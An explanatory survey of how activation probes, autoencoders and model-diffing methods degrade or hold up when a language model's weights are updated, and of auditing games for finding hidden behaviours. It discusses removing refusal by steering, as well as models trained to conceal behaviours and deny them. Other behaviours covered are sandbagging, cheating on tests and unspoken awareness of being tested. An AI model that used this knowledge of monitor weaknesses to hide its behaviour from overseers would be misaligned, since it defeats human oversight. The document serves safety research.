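A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A researcher picks a layer, runs labelled prompts through the model and records the vector of activations $x$ for each. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w\cdot x+b$ is high on one kind of prompt and low on the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on only 450 prompts from XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" so that alarming words alone don't reveal which requests are harmful.

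A *steering vector* also comes from labelled prompts, but researchers use it to change a model's behaviour. For refusal, they compute a direction $r$ by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding $r$ to a chat model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests. Replacing each activation $x$ with $x-r\,(r\cdot x)$, where $r$ is scaled to length one, removes the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ and can stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

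A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Drift*, the features $z$ and the reconstructed activations $\hat x$ are

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

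TopK keeps the largest values, here 100 out of 65,536, and sets the rest to zero. Training minimised $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, the squared error of the reconstruction, on activations from 2 billion tokens of text. Afterwards a person or another model labels each feature, for example "Python programming", based on the text that activates it most strongly.

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with a higher reward when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original.

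A *circuit description* states which parts of a network carry out a task and what information they pass to one another. Researchers test it by altering or switching off those parts and observing how the output changes.

Every one of these tools depends on the weights of the model that produced the activations.

### A probe and a rotated concept

Suppose the activations at one layer of the coding assistant have only two dimensions. When a request is about malware, the model adds the vector $(1,0)$ to them. A probe with $w=(1,0)$ scores malware requests 1 and all other requests 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two.

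An update now rotates the model's malware direction by 60 degrees, to $(\cos 60°,\sin 60°)\approx(0.5,\,0.87)$. The update has changed the later layers to match, so the model still recognises malware requests and treats them as before. But the old probe's score for them is

$$w\cdot(0.5,\,0.87)=0.5$$

The signal has fallen by half and is now at the threshold. If other features of each request add random noise to the score, with a standard deviation of one third, the probe caught 93% of malware requests before the update and catches 50% after it. It raises false alarms on 7% of other requests both before and after, so the false alarm rate alone would not reveal the drop. A new probe with $w=(0.5,\,0.87)$ would catch 93% again.

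The old steering vector fails too. Removing everything along $(1,0)$ from the rotated vector leaves $(0,\,0.87)$, which still contains 75% of the malware signal.

In this simple picture, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ multiplies the probe's signal by $\cos\theta$. The signal falls to 96% of its original strength at 17 degrees, 82% at 35 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

### Probes on updated models

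Real updates rotate the directions that represent concepts. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees relative to the base model.

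The probes still worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). AUCs on the base models ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, and moving a probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe found, more than the 82–86% that the cosine rule predicted. The rule assumes that each class forms a round cloud of activations, which is rarely true, and part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores.

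AUC measures only how well the scores rank unsafe prompts above safe ones. A monitor also needs a threshold, and the thresholds transferred less well. On a second set, made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. Since the AUC had hardly changed, the scores had probably risen for both safe and unsafe prompts.

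In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran a larger set of tests and got much less reassuring results. Duan fitted probes at six layers in each of two chat models, then updated the models in up to twelve ways. After quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, fewer than 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUC. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, 43% lost that much, and about 14% fell below an AUC of 0.70, the level under which Duan counts a probe as unusable.

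The average hides large differences between probes. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization:

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Lost 0.05 or more | Became unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

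Both papers tested probes on XSTest (the last row), and both found little change there. Tsatsos used a layer that performed well for each probe, while Duan's figures include layers that a developer might not have chosen.

Privacy probes also did badly in *NeuroFilter* (2026), which describes a filter that uses probes to protect private information. When its probes were moved from the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B to the chat version, accuracy fell at most layers but held steady at several later ones. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property that fine-tuning can displace easily. Some of Duan's adapters were also trained to remove personal information from text, which may have altered the activations the probe used. But adapters trained on refusals barely affected the XSTest probe, so the subject of an update doesn't reliably predict which probes it will break.

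In most cases the updated models still contained the information. Duan fitted new probes to them in 42 cases, and the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Refitting a probe takes almost no computation but requires labelled examples, up to 700 per probe in these tests.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe then scores $Ax$ instead of the new activation $x$. In the two-dimensional example, $A$ would be a rotation of 60 degrees in the opposite direction. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired them all. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original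 level. The method works only if the developer has kept the old checkpoint.

A probe's direction can also remain largely unchanged through quite specific training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 personas and fitted a new truth probe to each fine-tuned version. The old and new probes differed somewhat, but by nearly the same amount when both were applied to the original model as when both were applied to the fine-tuned one. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the truth direction little.

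A frozen probe can stop working if the training itself uses the probe's score. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). Probes that the researchers kept refitting could still detect harmful content, even though they rotated by up to about 90 degrees.

### Autoencoders can reconstruct well and still mislead

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, and by that measure it often still works well after the model's weights change. Kissane and colleagues (2024, cited by Tsatsos) applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. Replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. On an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma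 model, however, a transferred autoencoder reconstructed activations poorly.

Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models. When autoencoders trained on the base models were transferred to the chat models, the share of variance they failed to reconstruct rose by 7–8%. Switching to chat text raised it by about 5%, and the new weights added only 2–3%. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, though they used only half a billion training tokens, a quarter as many.

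Reconstruction still works even after some drastic changes to the weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when the weights to remove were chosen by a careful method, and to 7.7% when the smallest weights were removed.

The set of active features is less stable. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens for which the base and chat models' activations differed most. The autoencoder still reconstructed these activations fairly well, but it used different features for the two models. Only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning mostly keeps the existing features but changes when they are active.

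Refusal features changed substantially between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in each model, only 5 were the same. When a direction built from the chat model's own features was used to try to switch off refusal in that model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. With a direction built from the base model's features, it fell only to about 70%. An auditor who listed refusal features before the update would mostly be monitoring the wrong ones afterwards, even though the autoencoder's reconstruction score looked fine.

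Continual learning involves many updates in a row. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested repeated updates on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each model for five rounds, each time only on text written by the previous round's model, and gave a copy of each the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth round, the models trained on their own text predicted real text much worse than the copies did. Their perplexity was 2.13 times as high for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times as high for Gemma 2 2B.

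The original autoencoders' reconstructions got worse with each round. In Gemma, the early layer hardly changed, the middle layer changed moderately and the late layer changed a lot. Training the old autoencoder a little more on each new model restored most of the lost reconstruction quality.

In Pythia, though, adapting the autoencoder did not restore the usefulness of single features. Gupte and colleagues found that detecting various concepts from only one, two or five features still got worse over the rounds. Detection from all the features together barely declined, so the information was still present but more spread out. In Gemma, the results for single features were mixed.

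A two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose an autoencoder has features with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and malware activates only the first. After further training, the directions might be $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$. Any point in the plane is still a combination of the two, so the reconstruction is as good as ever. But the malware vector is now

$$(1,0)\approx 0.71\times(0.71,\,0.71)+0.71\times(0.71,\,-0.71)$$

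Both features are now partly active for malware, and the label "malware" fits neither. This example leaves out the requirement that few features be active at once. That requirement pushes training somewhat toward the original pair.

Training only on a model's own unfiltered text is harsher than most proposals for continual learning. The comparison measures only the extra damage from that text, so it doesn't show how much worse an existing autoencoder would fit the model after five rounds of ordinary training. Each model also went through the five rounds only once.

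A frozen autoencoder can also measure drift in the model, even when the autoencoder's labels are no longer reliable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out that if the autoencoder stays the same, any change in its features must come from the model.

### Tools that describe activations in words

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested natural language autoencoders made for four open models on fine-tuned versions of those models. Most of these versions came from a set of 20 per model, each trained with a light adapter to hide a different secret word. The paper measured how much of the variance in the activations was preserved after translation into words and back.

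The light fine-tuning did little harm to reconstruction in the three smaller models, which have 7 to 27 billion parameters, and often improved it slightly. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reconstruction got worse in every case, by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word (on a scale where 1 is perfect). The Llama tool started out more accurate, so even after these drops it was about as accurate as the tool for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original tool was unusable on one heavily retrained model, a coding version of Qwen trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens.

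In all four models, fine-tuning moved the activations three to five times as far on prompts about the secret word as on neutral prompts. A developer who checks a tool on general prompts after an update will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works on the subject the model just learned about.

Refitting takes much more compute here than for a probe, because it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the tools further for a related purpose, but only for the two smallest models because of the compute required.

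There is less evidence on circuit descriptions. According to Tsatsos, Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property, and found that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, only more strongly. But Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the way a model computes refusal depends on how its developer trained it, and that some training methods produce a distinct mechanism. Circuit descriptions have no quick correction like the matrix $A$, so after an update someone has to repeat the experiments that supported them.

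### Reading a model during test-time training

TTT-E2E goes through about 128 versions of its weights while reading a 128,000-token document, then discards them all. Another user's document produces a different set, so fitting a new probe to each version would be impractical.

A fixed tool still works on part of the network. TTT-E2E's fast weights are all in the last quarter of the network, so a probe placed before them works exactly as it would on a frozen model. But the probe can't detect anything the fast weights have stored, because that information affects only the layers after the probe.

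In the later layers, a developer could fit a probe to activations recorded at many points in many documents, with updates switched on. This may work because the outer loop trains the slow weights to work with the changing fast weights, so the fast weights have to produce information in a form that the fixed parts of the network can use. That should limit how far a concept's direction can rotate between chunks. To measure the rotation rather than assume it is small, a developer could save the fast weights at several points in a document and run the same labelled prompts with each saved set.

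Duan's tests are the closest evidence on test-time training with adapters, such as the method that trains on each ARC puzzle. Some of the LoRA adapters in those tests were added only while the model ran, and others were merged permanently into its weights. In both cases, AUC fell by at least 0.05 for 43% of probes, so a temporary adapter can degrade probes as much as a permanent one. However, Duan's adapters stayed fixed throughout each test, whereas the ARC method trains a new one for each puzzle.

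It may also be possible to interpret the fast weights directly. When only the last layer of the inner network changes, the formula from Liu and colleagues gives its output as a sum with one term per earlier token. In the two-key example, the first key ended up returning $(0.64,\,0.6)$, which is

$$1\times(1,0)+0.6\times(-0.6,\,1)$$

The first term comes from the first pair and the second from the pair that interfered with it. Researchers could record these terms to see which earlier tokens were affecting the current output, much as they inspect attention. The terms would show where a stored item came from but not what the model was using it for. Liu and colleagues' experiment with reversed gradients is also a reason not to treat the fast weights as a simple list of stored pairs. The formula doesn't cover TTT-E2E.

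### What production monitors need when the model changes

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, although its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence (Lindsey, 2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better. Over the year before the post, the team shifted its focus towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year before Lindsey's post, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

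One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Activations can contain information that the written text leaves out. During its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

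These monitors are hard to evaluate even on a frozen model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. If the model is frozen, a developer can fit and test the monitor once per release. If the model keeps learning, someone has to retest the monitor after each update, using prompts related to what the model has just learned, and reset its threshold.

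A developer could easily do this for a probe within a cycle as short as Composer's five hours. Duan also found that software could predict fairly well, before an update, which probes were likely to fail, so a developer short of time could check those first. Retraining a natural language autoencoder for a large model every five hours looks much less realistic. Other tools may be easier to refit. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 to show which concepts a model represents at its middle layers, is a single matrix for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it is an average of gradients taken from the model itself, so refitting it requires no labels or second model. But if each customer has a separate set of learned weights, even checks that take little compute have to be repeated for every customer.

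Autoencoders have one practical advantage over probes because software can detect, without labels, when an autoencoder suddenly reconstructs activations badly. A probe returns only a number, which looks the same whether or not the probe still works. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal every change, though, since the refusal features changed while reconstruction stayed good.

Repairing an old tool lets it detect only what it could detect before. A realigned malware probe still detects only malware, and a frozen autoencoder has no feature for a concept the model learned after the autoencoder was trained. Natural language autoencoders are less restricted because they can describe an activation in any words, but they were trained only on the original model's activations.

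## Can one read what an update has taught a model?

An update may teach a model something that nobody has built a tool to detect. *Model diffing* compares the model before and after the update to look for such changes.

An alternative is to read the training data, which is probably the best place to start for a small update. But Cursor's updates draw on billions of tokens, too many for a person to read. Even when people can read the data, they may not be able to tell how it will change a model, as with the lists of numbers that made a model fond of cats.

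Researchers have mostly tested diffing methods on *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. They can then check whether a method finds that behaviour, though training it in deliberately may also make it easier to find.

### The weight difference itself

The simplest comparison subtracts the old weights from the new ones. In the two-key example, the second gradient step changed the matrix by

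$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.36&-0.48\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The row on the right is the second key, and the column is the error that the step corrected. Someone with only the matrix before and after the step could recover both vectors up to scale, and so learn which input the step responded to and how it changed the output.

A real update adds up thousands of such products, and the sum no longer shows its parts. The usual way to simplify it is a singular value decomposition,

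$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

with the largest $\sigma$ first. Each term says that when an input points along $v_i$, the updated layer adds $\sigma_iu_i$ to its output. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight terms per matrix, while an update to all the weights can have thousands. Even eight are hard to read. The decomposition makes the directions perpendicular to one another, so if an update taught the model two related things, each term may be a mixture of both. Someone also has to work out what a direction means, by finding texts that activate it and seeing how it affects the model's answers.

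A low-rank update can teach a model a lot. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), rank-1 adapters brought a model close to a perfect score on two spatial reasoning tasks, as long as the training examples included the intermediate steps. The size of an update is also a poor guide to how much the model learned. In the same paper, another weight change improved the model, but shuffling its entries within each matrix removed the improvement while leaving the size of the change the same.

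Software can learn to recognise patterns in adapters that a person can't. *W2T* (2026) trains a network to predict, from an adapter's weights alone, what kind of data produced it or how well the adapter will do on a test. This is complicated because the two thin matrices in an adapter aren't unique. For any invertible matrix $G$, $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$, so two adapters with very different numbers can have exactly the same effect. Such networks also need many labelled adapters for the same base model and can predict only the labels they trained on.

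### Crosscoders and their false discoveries

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It reads the same text through both, turns the two sets of activations into one list of features $z$, and reconstructs each model's activations separately:

$$\hat x_{\text{old}}=W_{\text{old}}\,z,\qquad \hat x_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{new}}\,z$$

Every feature therefore has two directions, $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$, and their lengths show which model uses it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, compare them with the ratio

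$$R=\frac{\lVert d_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

A ratio near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A ratio near 0 means only the new model does, so the feature may be something the update taught.

Some of these candidates are false. Suppose both models represent "customer account" in the same way, with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. The crosscoder could use one shared feature for this, or one feature for the old model and another for the new. A common penalty for using too many features multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its two directions, one per model, and adds the results. The penalty is $1\times(1+1)=2$ for the shared feature and $1\times(1+0)+1\times(0+1)=2$ for the separate pair. Because these are equal, training may produce the pair, which makes an old concept look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts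 in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this *latent decoupling*. It recommends limiting the number of active features instead, because the shared solution uses one and the pair uses two.

That limit makes the opposite mistake more likely. A narrow update changes the activations only slightly and on few inputs, so the crosscoder spends its limited features on what the models have in common. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a second loss,

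$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}})-(W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved features. They tested this on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, looking at the three features in each that were most specific to the new model. In every organism they found features that changed the trained behaviour when they strengthened or weakened them. For the model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, one feature responded to cats together with scores and game levels. However, the researchers knew what each model had learned when they interpreted its features.

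A feature can also look new because the text is new, even if the change in weights has little to do with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of the text and the weights. Researchers start with an autoencoder for the old model and train it further in three stages, first on the old model with the new data, then on the new model with the old data, then on the new model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the update.

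This work may be unnecessary. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the two models' written answers and describe the differences. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and the descriptions were usually more general.

### Traces in unrelated text

An update can affect a model even on text that has nothing to do with what it learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts through the old and new models and averaged the difference at a middle layer:

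$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{old}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the vector of activations at token $j$ of text $x_n$. The texts cover many topics, so their individual effects mostly cancel, leaving what the update added everywhere.

The researchers interpreted this vector in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt to see which tokens the model predicted, and they added it to the new model's activations while the model wrote. For the cat-loving model, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model started writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

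They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. "Broad purpose" is a generous standard, since naming cake baking was enough for a model trained on false facts about cakes. The agent with the results got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the agent without them for 1%.

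Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely, whatever the prompt. When they removed the direction $\bar\delta$ from the change in activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models they tested this on also got better at predicting ordinary text.

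If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it does. Adding one part of ordinary text to ten parts of fine-tuning data made them much fainter, and with equal parts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the effect. But ordinary chat training also left little or no trace, even though it changes a model a great deal.

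Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further by comparing outputs instead of activations. A *logit* is the score a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Their method computes the change in every token's logit,

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens $v$ whose logits rose the most, then counts how often each token made the list.

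Suppose training on the team's code raises the logit of `load_ledger` by 3 in an article about the weather. The token's probability rises about twentyfold ($e^3\approx20$), for example from one in ten million to one in 500,000. Nobody reading the model's answers would notice the change, but the token would be near the top of a list ranked by logit increase.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the method of Minder and colleagues at every ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data in the comparison, up to two to one. It needs only the logits, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the weights.

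The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The token list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, came from a belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The results depended on the reference texts, and one belief, that Spanish answers score better if they mention a colour, showed up only when those texts included Spanish. A change in behaviour may be harder to find than a change in subject matter, because a tendency such as giving in to pressure has no obvious words associated with it.

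### Training a model to describe its own update

Another approach is to have the updated model say what it has learned. Models aren't good at this without help, so researchers train an adapter for the purpose. They make many copies of a base model $M$, give each copy $M_i$ a known change, and write a description $y_i$ of it. They then train a single adapter $A$ to minimise

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q)$$

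where $q$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and $M_i\oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter added. If this works, the same adapter should also make a new copy describe a change that nobody has labelled.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave each of 4,760 model copies a favourite topic that it brought up only after a secret three-digit code. They tested the adapter on 100 held-back copies without giving it the code. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its answers averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the model without the adapter.

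The adapter was much less useful outside the task it had trained on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when the copies had learned news stories instead. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, and it got 0 out of 100 right. They suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder in principle, just as it is easy to see that a program can print "yes" but very hard to find the password that makes it do so. This is a serious gap for safety, because it often matters most when a hidden behaviour will appear.

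Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the method work more widely by using a larger model and hundreds of copies with many kinds of behaviour, then training the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones. On the model with 52 hidden beliefs, the adapter revealed 16, compared with 2 without it, but never the model's underlying aim of getting high scores from reward models. The adapter also partly detected an attack in which a model learns to answer harmful requests in code, naming the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts.

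Its main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to make it claim one anyway. In one test for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), 33.0% of answers from two sandbagging models described such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that weren't sandbagging.

Tools that describe activations in words can also help, though they show what a model represents at one moment, not what an update changed. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations, and these models matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims such tools make and found that longer training could make the tools worse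 at some auditing tasks.

### Persona vectors

The problem is much easier if a developer knows which trait to worry about. *Persona vectors*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can construct one from a written description of the trait. The software generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then takes the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, as with the steering vector for refusal.

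To measure the effect of an update, the developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and computes

$$s=v\cdot(\bar a_{\text{new}}-\bar a_{\text{old}})$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $\bar a$ is the average activation. A positive $s$ means that the model has moved towards the trait.

A developer can also use the same vector to flag training data before the model learns from it. The developer has the current model answer the prompts in the new data and compares its answers with the ones in the data. If the answers in the data lie further along the flattery direction, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. This would suit a system that learns from user ratings, because the highly rated answers may well be the flattering ones. Scoring each example separately also helps to find a few bad ones that would hardly change the average of a large batch.

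A persona vector covers one trait that somebody chose in advance, and like any other probe, it becomes less reliable as the weights change. It's also unclear how well the screening would work on data with no visible connection to the trait, such as the lists of numbers.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. The best-known one, from 2025, used the original version of the model with 52 false beliefs. Three of the four teams could examine the weights and training data, and all three discovered the model's hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Goel and colleagues note that no team had the model from before the training, so none could use diffing.

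A game about sandbagging went worse for the auditors. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team classified only one model correctly in a set of two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. Some techniques looked promising once the team knew the answers, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this is weak evidence that they would have worked during the game. The game involved only one team and ten models, so it provides little evidence about how often audits succeed.

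In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They gave each copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. They did this in four ways for each behaviour, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

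| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and the best tool that uses activations | 44% |
| Chat, and many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and an introspection adapter | 59% |

The figures for activation tools and the introspection adapter come from Shenoy and colleagues, who used the same procedure. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for raw text continuations, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

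These averages combine results that differ widely between the four kinds of training. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool in the original study improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training produces behaviour most like what a model picks up by itself.

The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the same tools.

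### Small, broad and frequent updates

In most of these tests, researchers planted one strong, narrow behaviour in each model, whereas an assistant that learns from use learns a little about many things at a time. Minder et al. and Sheshadri et al. both warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find.

Replay, the usual protection against forgetting, makes an update's traces even fainter and harder to read. It requires mixing in about as much older data as hid much of the signal in tests by Minder and colleagues. Diff Mining handles mixed data better, but its tests still involved planted behaviours.

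The best evidence on real changes comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for their own purposes and measured how each changed the model's responses to 1,523 harmful requests. They trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given area, such as fraud. Their own adapter design processes the base model's output and the change from the downloaded adapter separately, to make the change easier to detect.

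On new models and new areas of risk, this design was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. In areas that the introspection adapter had trained on, accuracy was higher, at 72.6% for Qwen and 60.6% for Gemma, compared with 64.6% and 53.7% for the most common answer. A developer could get some use out of these predictions, but they are far from showing what an update has done. Running the harmful requests themselves would be more reliable.

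Small changes also add up. Suppose each update makes a model slightly more flattering, by 0.01 on some scale, and also moves it up or down at random by about 0.1. The drift in a single update is a tenth of the noise, so nobody could detect it. After 900 updates the drift adds up to 9, while the random movements partly cancel and come to about $0.1\times\sqrt{900}=3$. The drift is now easy to see, but only by comparing the model with the version from 900 updates ago. A developer should therefore compare each new checkpoint with both its immediate predecessor and the last one that testers examined in full.

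The longer comparison includes everything else the model has learned in the meantime. That may not matter much if one lesson is strong and recent. When Minder and colleagues compared their model organisms with the original base model, so that the difference included all of the chat training, the agent did about as well as before. But a slow drift would be neither strong nor recent. At one update every five hours, 900 updates take six months, and people would be using the model throughout.

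Whether an audit can keep up with the updates depends on the method:

| Method | Work before the first audit | Work for each update |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | None | The first five tokens of 10,000 texts, through both models |
| Diff Mining | None | The first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, through both models |
| Delta-Crosscoder | None | Training a new crosscoder on about 200 million tokens |
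| Introspection adapter | Making hundreds of models with known behaviours | About 100 questions |
| AuditBench's agent | Setting up its tools | 25,000 tokens of investigation per attempt |
| Human team | Recruiting people who don't know the answer | Tens of hours of researchers' time |

The first two would easily fit into Composer's five-hour cycle. At 50 tokens a second, AuditBench's agent would write its 25,000 tokens in just over eight minutes, plus the time its tools take, so a developer could run many attempts in parallel on every checkpoint. A human audit that took 40 hours of work would need eight people working without a break to finish before the next release. An introspection adapter is quick to use but, like other fitted tools, would need retesting as the model changed.

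More frequent updates also cause more false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of harmless updates, a developer releasing an update every five hours would get a false alarm about every four days. The developer could manage that for one shared model, but not for thousands of customers who each have their own adapter.

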